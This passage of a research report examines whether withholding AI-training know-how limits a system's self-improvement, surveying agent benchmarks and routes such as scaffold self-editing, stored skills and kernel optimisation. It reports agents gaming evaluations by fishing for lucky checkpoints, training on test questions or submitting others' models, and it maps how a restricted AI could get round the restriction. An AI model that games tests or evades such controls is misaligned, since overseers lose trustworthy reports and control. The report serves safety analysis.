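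The gap is small, since going from 3,290 steps to 2,600 makes training only 1.27 times as efficient, or about seven weeks of progress at the sixfold yearly rate. Prime Intellect mentions a much weaker result from NanoGPT-Bench, another test on the contest. Agents had 2.7 days on eight chips and recovered less than 10% of the progress humans made in five months.

Most models thought of similar changes, and the best ones did better because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline tests, measured the noise themselves and returned to rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. A system trained for experimental physics would already have these habits, so removing training know-how would leave it with much of what made Fable 5 successful.

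Mathematics alone was less reliable. One model, Kimi K3, calculated new coefficients for Muon's iteration that made the singular values almost exactly equal, which seems best in theory. But the model trained with them had a slightly worse loss, 3.2890 instead of 3.2868.

### A search for a data mixture

Data recipes looked like better candidates for withholding than optimizers, and Hugging Face has tested how well an AI agent can search for one. It gave Claude Opus 5 11,000 GPU-hours to find the best training data for a 2-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. That model and its training code were fixed. Each trial took eight chips about 38 hours, so the agent could train only 19 models.

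The best mixture raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. It repeated scarce data, put long answers before short ones, and kept the two thirds of each image source whose text best matched the images. After several confusing results had misled it, the agent also found that the grading program was rejecting correct answers because of a line break.

The human baseline had taken five researchers several months and more than 200,000 GPU-hours. It isn't fair to call the agent 18 times as efficient, because it started with what those hours had produced, a pool of 24 million examples from 185 sources, already rated for properties such as relevance. Still, the agent needed only 19 trials to beat an experienced team's best mixture by a clear margin, which suggests that a system with a few dozen chips could recover much of this kind of know-how.

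### Where agents still fail

Agents do worse when they need a new method rather than a better combination of known ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline. It compared their results with a human-designed method that appeared after their training data ended. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

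Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% when adjusted for its slower training. The model seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs so that chance would improve their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still fell short of its published result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Some of the failure therefore came from poor execution, which a restriction on know-how would not change. The test also covers only one method, but it supports the earlier judgment that post-training recipes are hard to rediscover.

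In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research judgment more directly, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for chips. The agents could search the web, but the answers were not on it. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

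The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and spent less than half their budget for model use. Their own automated reviews kept recommending rejection, and they mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

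The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two questions are a tiny sample. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and the other was about detecting changes in tabular data, so neither concerned large-scale training. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement of a known score. This matters for the restriction because much training know-how consists of thresholds, proportions and settings, which an agent can find by improving a score.

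### What the agents had already read

None of the agents' successes shows that a system trained without the know-how could find it, because these agents were trained on so much of it. *ResearchGym* (2026) raises this problem for several research benchmarks with older tasks, whose solutions are probably in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen the speedrun records. Cutting off an agent's internet access does not remove what its model learned in pretraining.

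Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and every winning ingredient resembled something in the literature. The results can't show whether the agents remembered these ideas or reached them because they come naturally to anyone who understands optimization.

| Search | What the searcher knew | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Real and colleagues | Nothing | Program structure, operations and tasks |
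| Chen and colleagues | Nothing | AdamW, gradients and a schedule |
| Zhao and colleagues | The literature, perhaps including the records | The previous record's script |
| Prime Intellect, without internet | The literature up to each model's cutoff | A tuned Muon script |
| Hugging Face | The literature on data mixtures | A rated data pool and working code |
| Owen and Bye | The literature, except the target method | A strong baseline |

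The evolutionary searches probably took far more trials than a capable but ignorant system would need, because they made random changes without any reasoning. The agents probably took far fewer, because they knew the literature. The number a domain-restricted system would need lies somewhere in the very wide range between the two.

The agents' failures are more informative than their successes. If a model trained on almost everything published about AI training can't find a method in 3,000 GPU-hours, an equally capable model trained on none of it would probably fail too. Prime Intellect's finding that models became slightly more creative without access to papers is a small reason for doubt. Such failures also become outdated quickly as models improve. In the tests without internet access, GPT-5.5, which the company had already used in May, closed only 8% of the gap, while Fable 5 closed 82%.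 Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than any in these tests.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether they have read the know-how. It could work like this:

1. Pretrain one model on a corpus without training know-how. Pretrain the other on a corpus that has lost the same amount of unrelated technical text, so that any difference comes from the subject rather than the amount.
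2. Train both to write and run code, using practice problems that don't involve machine learning.
3. Confirm that the filtered model lacks the know-how and matches the other in mathematics and ordinary programming.
4. Give both the same task, chips and time, and record the best result at each level of compute.
5. Use each model's best recipe to train a much larger network.

The task materials can leak know-how. A speedrun script that already includes Muon gives the agents the results of years of work, so they should start with a plain network and simple gradient descent. Software libraries are harder to strip of know-how. A standard library lists AdamW by name, with default values for its settings, and a model can learn a lot from the list of options. Evaluators could remove these parts, or run the test with and without them to see how much they help.

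Each model needs repeated runs because results vary by chance. Prime Intellect found that two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. If the results follow a bell curve, ten runs of each model would determine the difference between their averages to within about 43 steps. Fable 5 had gained 280 steps after 24 hours, so the experiment could detect a loss of about 15% of such a gain. Twenty day-long runs on eight chips each would take 3,840 GPU-hours.

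Training the models would take much more. Small filtered models wouldn't work, because they couldn't improve the script even with the know-how, so the comparison would show no difference. The models have to be good enough to do research, so a leading developer would probably have to run the experiment. If the know-how were stored in a removable group of neurons, as in the GRAM method described earlier, one pretraining run could supply both models. A cheaper substitute is to repeat Epoch AI's test with many methods published after a model's cutoff, but the model would still have the older know-how.

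The result should include both the extra compute for the search and the quality of the recipe it finds. If T is the compute for a planned large run with the unfiltered model's recipe, and the filtered model's recipe needs r times as much, then

extra compute = extra search + (r − 1) × T

Suppose the unfiltered model reaches some score after 200 GPU-hours and the filtered one needs 1,400. The search takes seven times as long, but at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the extra 1,200 GPU-hours come to only about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.17% of a training run of 10²⁴ operations. If the filtered model's recipe then needs 1.3 times the compute at full size, that adds 3 × 10²³ operations, over 170 times as much as the extra search. A test that stopped at the small task would miss nearly all of the extra compute.

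Evaluators should repeat the search with the removed documents in the prompt, as in the tests of the filter. Testing models of several sizes would show whether more capable ones need the know-how less, which matters most to anyone building a future system.

### When small runs mislead

Some findings from small runs are luck. Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the average loss of eight runs beat the target by 0.0014, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand attempts. This implies that the loss of single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If an agent tests 100 useless changes once each, the best of them will appear to lower the loss by about 0.003. Repeating the promising tests solves this problem, and any system with knowledge of statistics would find that solution.

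Repetition does not help when a change really works on small models but not on large ones. Chen and colleagues saw this during the search that produced the Lion optimizer. The programs kept improving on the tiny tasks used in the search while getting worse on tasks about 500 times as large. In half of 50 searches, this divergence began early. The team therefore tested the best candidates on tasks 10 times as large as the search tasks, and those that beat the baseline moved on to tasks 100 times as large.

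Even after this selection, Lion's advantage depended on the setting. It clearly beat AdamW in training models of up to 731 million parameters on two smaller text collections. With models of up to 7.5 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion tokens of text, it reached the same loss as the comparison optimizer but scored slightly higher on language tasks.

According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), whether such a discovery carries over depends on how well the small task matches the large one in loss shape, gradient statistics, model size and hardware limits. Hugging Face similarly warns that its agent's findings about data mixtures might not hold for larger budgets, partly because a run ten times as long would have to repeat the entire data pool about five times. Some faults, such as SOAP's failure at 8 billion parameters, are easy to overlook until a run is large enough for them to ruin it.

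A system without a large cluster can't run the final checks on the changes its search finds. Lion's intended uses could require days of training on 512 chips, and one day of that training would take a single chip about 17 months, if the model fitted on it. Suppose a search on small models leaves 20 promising changes, of which five would work at full scale, and a reliable check of each takes 10²² operations. A developer with a cluster can test all 20 using 20% as much compute as a training run of 10²⁴ operations. A single chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need almost 16 years for the same tests. A system that has read the technical reports may be able to identify the five without running them.

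Muon is the best evidence that small experiments can be enough, although engineers had to modify it before it worked in large models. A restricted system with one machine might well discover the original Muon, but without larger runs it would have trouble finding out that the optimizer needed changes.

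## Checking self-improvement routes that avoid large training runs

A restricted system may be able to improve itself even if it never rediscovers any training techniques. The model is only one part of an AI system, and developers or the system itself can improve the other parts, or get more out of the same model, with little or no training.

### Better prompts and scaffolds

Changing the text and code around a model requires no training. A clearer prompt or a better editing tool takes effect immediately and leaves the weights unchanged.

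Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had a coding agent make such changes to itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead. Its loop has four steps:

1. Pick an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many offspring lowers it.
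2. Have the agent read the logs of its own test tasks and propose one new feature.
3. Have it write that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising agents go on to longer tests.

The first agent had one tool for running commands and one for editing files. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to view only part of a file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

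Selecting agents by their scores inflated some of those scores. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38%, about 7 points more than on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat high for the same reason. But much of the gain was real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its search. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

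The model's weights stayed fixed, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes the success of an agent's descendants into account, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

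All of this takes ordinary software engineering and careful reading of error logs, not training know-how, so the restriction would not prevent it. Builders could also remove texts about prompts and agents, but a system that can program could probably reinvent a better editing tool by studying its own failures.

### More computation per answer

A system can also use more compute on each question. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a program can recognize a correct answer. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 89% for ten attempts and 99% for twenty. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts give a 1% chance and 1,000 give 63%, and if it never succeeds, more attempts don't help.

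*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites evidence that spending compute on search and revision can work better than spending it on a larger model. It also cites the well-known result that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. A study of literary translation found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness less reliably.

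A system restricted to mathematics is unusually well placed to use this route because a proof checker can give it reliable feedback. The route requires only elementary probability, so withholding training know-how has no effect. However, the improvement is temporary, because the system has to use the extra compute again on the next problem unless it saves what it learned.

### Stored skills and memory

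*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that saves its lessons as text (instructions, reusable skills and memories of past tasks) while the model and the scaffold stay fixed. It first reads the documents of a new field, writes a guide to them and practises on tasks it makes up. Then it repeats a cycle on real training tasks. Copies of the model attempt the tasks, other copies work out why some attempts failed and edit the stored text, and the system keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones.

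The test used a fictional law firm with 9,288 files. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on a grading list. On 100 tasks that the system had not learned from, its score rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. For example, when looking for clauses that stop a company from seeking rival buyers, the system at first treated only a clause headed "No-Shop" as decisive. After learning, it also looked for other headings and judged each clause by what it restricted.

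The 55% is the best test score from five rounds of learning. Choosing the round with the best score on the training tasks would have given 48%, which is still a large improvement.

Whether the restriction affects this route depends on what the system reads and does. A library of legal skills contains no training know-how. But if the system reads technical reports or runs training experiments, it can save what it learns to its memory and use it on the next task without retraining. Filtering the pretraining corpus doesn't prevent that. Builders would have to apply the same inclusion rule to the stored files, which is at least possible because the files are readable text.

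### Fine-tuning on one chip

Light fine-tuning changes the weights but needs very little compute. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 chip to post-train one of four small models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) for one of seven benchmarks. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.0014% of a 10²⁴-operation training run. The agents could search the web but received no starter code or training data.

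The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, reached an average of 23.2%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, in a slightly different format, raised the untrained models to 18.1%, about 5 points below the best agent's result from ten hours of training.

Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained a Google model to make 89% of its function calls correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Function calls require an exact format, which a model can learn quickly. The best agent averaged only 5% on competition mathematics, compared with 29.2% for the official models. The agents had one advantage, since each prepared for a single benchmark while the official models have to be good at many things. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or by submitting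 a model that someone else had already post-trained.

These results are from March 2026, and agents were improving quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. Developers have since released much stronger models than those in the table, so 23.2% is better read as a lower bound on what agents can do now. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page charts results from the public leaderboard.

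The restriction does affect this route. In one run, an agent searched for a particular public dataset by name, filtered out examples that overlapped with the test and trained only a small set of added weights. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time. It cut the number to 20,000, and after a final round with 30,000 the model's coding score had risen from 0% to 37.3%. A restricted system that knew general computing could also have cut the number of examples, but it would have had to work out which data to use. It could recover from some mistakes, because each trial takes so little compute.

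Fine-tuning a small model does not improve the system that does it. To improve itself this way, the system would need access to its own weights and enough chips to train them, and a developer can deny it both.

### Faster code for the same model

If a program does the same arithmetic in less time, the same chips can train or run more models. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for such programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. People supply instructions, a working program and an evaluator. Language models suggest changes to programs in a database, the evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the database for further changes.

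Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.
- A better way of dividing up a large matrix multiplication made one kernel, a small program that runs on a chip, 23% faster. This cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.
- A kernel for attention layers, FlashAttention, became up to 32.5% faster.

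The second result shows that a large speedup in one part of training can have a small effect on the total. Making a kernel 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its running time. If that saving was 1% of all training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress used earlier, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress.

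Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports a larger gain at the payments company Klarna, which used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. That equals about five months of progress, although Klarna may have started from less optimized code than Google's. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a job that had taken people months.

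The restriction would barely affect this route. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found its improved kernel using only measurements of running time, without any details of the hardware. The other knowledge this route needs is general computing, which scientists need too. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to train and run its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. A rule that withheld fast kernels would have kept that speedup from chemists.

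### Do theorems make training cheaper?

Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices. In *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply*, Joubert lists this as one of the biggest computing expenses in training a language model and estimates that faster multiplication could save millions of dollars. A system that knew only mathematics might therefore seem able to speed up AI by proving a theorem.

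The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that mathematicians reduce this number by finding a shortcut for small matrices and applying it to large ones, treating blocks of numbers as single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When a program applies his method repeatedly, doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. AlphaEvolve found a method for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than using Strassen's method twice. Applying this method repeatedly lowers the exponent to about 2.79.

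Other methods had already brought the exponent down to about 2.37. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes the hope of reaching 2, the lowest value possible. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's models have proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. OpenAI published the faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since proved it again. On November 24 it released the proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalized in the proof-checking language Lean.

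An exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger, but practical speed also depends on the constant in front. Suppose the ordinary method takes n³ steps and a new one takes c × n^2.25. The new method takes fewer steps only when n^0.75 is greater than c. For a matrix 8,192 numbers wide, a realistic size in a language model, n^0.75 is about 861. If c were 100, the new method would need about a ninth as many steps. If c were a million, it would need fewer steps only at widths above 100 million, and a single matrix that wide would take up about 20 million gigabytes at 2 bytes per number.

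The exponent doesn't determine the constant c, and methods with very low exponents have generally had enormous constants. A count of steps also leaves out the time spent moving numbers between memory and processor, and AI chips have circuits designed for the ordinary method. In May, Weinstein (2026) wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that asymptotically faster methods still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday use. Proving a new exponent doesn't change that. To lower training costs, someone would have to turn the new method into a program that runs faster on real chips at the matrix sizes networks use and keeps rounding errors small.

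The most famous theorem in this area probably saves less today than AlphaEvolve's improved kernel. Less famous mathematics, such as the algebra behind μP and the iteration in Muon, has helped more. A restricted system would know all the mathematics behind μP and Muon, but it might not know that anyone needed the results.

### Engineers as part of the system

People can supply that missing purpose. An engineer could describe a sum of n terms of roughly equal size and ask what multiplier would keep the result the same as n grows. The answer shrinks as 1/n, which was the central step in the μP example. The system doesn't need to know that the terms come from a neural network. The engineer could also ask how often a machine that fails at random should save its work, and the system could derive Young's checkpoint rule with simple calculus.

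This division of labour is already common. People chose which parts of Google's software AlphaEvolve should work on. A researcher on the project told VentureBeat (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*) that the team looked for critical pieces where a speed-up would have the most impact. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler circuit for a chip, the designers checked that it was correct. Chen, Wang and Qu found that in nearly all the work they surveyed, people still check the results, even where a program supplies the feedback. They see choosing which problems matter as the main task that keeps people involved.

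The system's part in this exchange mostly doesn't depend on training know-how. Experienced engineers can turn their problems into mathematics and apply the answers to training themselves, but users who know little about training won't know what to ask. A builder could instead forbid staff to use the system for AI research, but that rule restricts people and would work the same way for an unrestricted system.

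### Do these routes run out?

The restriction would matter more if these routes soon stopped producing gains, because the system would then have to train a better model to make further progress.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that most self-improvement loops stall quickly. Repeated self-criticism, for instance, stops helping after a few rounds. They add that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on human-built benchmarks. Their other main concern is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and get worse. This is a risk when a system is fine-tuned on data it generated, but not when it only rewrites its scaffold.

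Recursa's results fit the pattern, with almost all the lasting benefit coming from the first round. The stronger of its two final systems scored 33% on the test tasks before learning from real tasks, then 48%, 55%, 43%, 52% and 48% after successive rounds. The other rose from 34% to 46% in the first round and ended at 40%. A score on 100 tasks can easily move by 5 points through chance, so the later differences mean little.

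The gains from faster code are also limited. Llama 3's training reached 41% of its chips' theoretical top speed, so perfect code for the same arithmetic on the same chips would have made it at most 2.4 times as fast, equivalent to about half a year of progress.

There is evidence on the other side. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, a version that scored worse than its parent at round 56 led to an agent that beat all its predecessors. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents do so, progress slowed much earlier. The evolved scaffold's result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet matters more, because it shows that gains made with one model can carry over to the next, so a stalled loop may start again when someone gives it a better model.

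Few studies can establish how long such loops keep working. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used to select it, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice more and tested the results. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the improvement procedure itself, four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with equal resources. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed agent doesn't meet that standard, because the two runs worked on different agents after the first few rounds.

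Self-improvement loops around a single frozen model probably stop producing gains eventually, but they can achieve a lot first. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without changing any weights. Once the gains stop, somebody has to train a better model, and the withheld know-how becomes useful again. If the developer's own engineers do that training, the restricted system can get the better model without having the know-how itself.

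### Where the restriction still matters

The four situations described earlier differ in which routes they leave open.

| Situation | Routes open to the system | What withholding know-how still does |
|---|---|---|
| It only answers questions | More computation per answer, if the developer allows it | Keeps training recipes out of its answers |
| It can run code on one machine | Better scaffolds, stored skills, faster code and perhaps fine-tuning of small models | Slows fine-tuning, and hides findings that appear only in large models |
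| It has a large cluster | All of these, plus training a successor | Delays the successor while the system repeats old experiments |
| People carry out its advice | Any route that those people can follow | Very little if they are experienced, more if they are not |

The restriction makes the most difference when a system has one machine and no expert help. Such a system can improve its tools and its code, but it can't run the experiments it would need to train a much better model. Even then, the developer has to control what the system may change. If it can edit its own scaffold and save whatever it learns, it can still use most of the routes that avoid training, and removing documents from the corpus won't prevent that.
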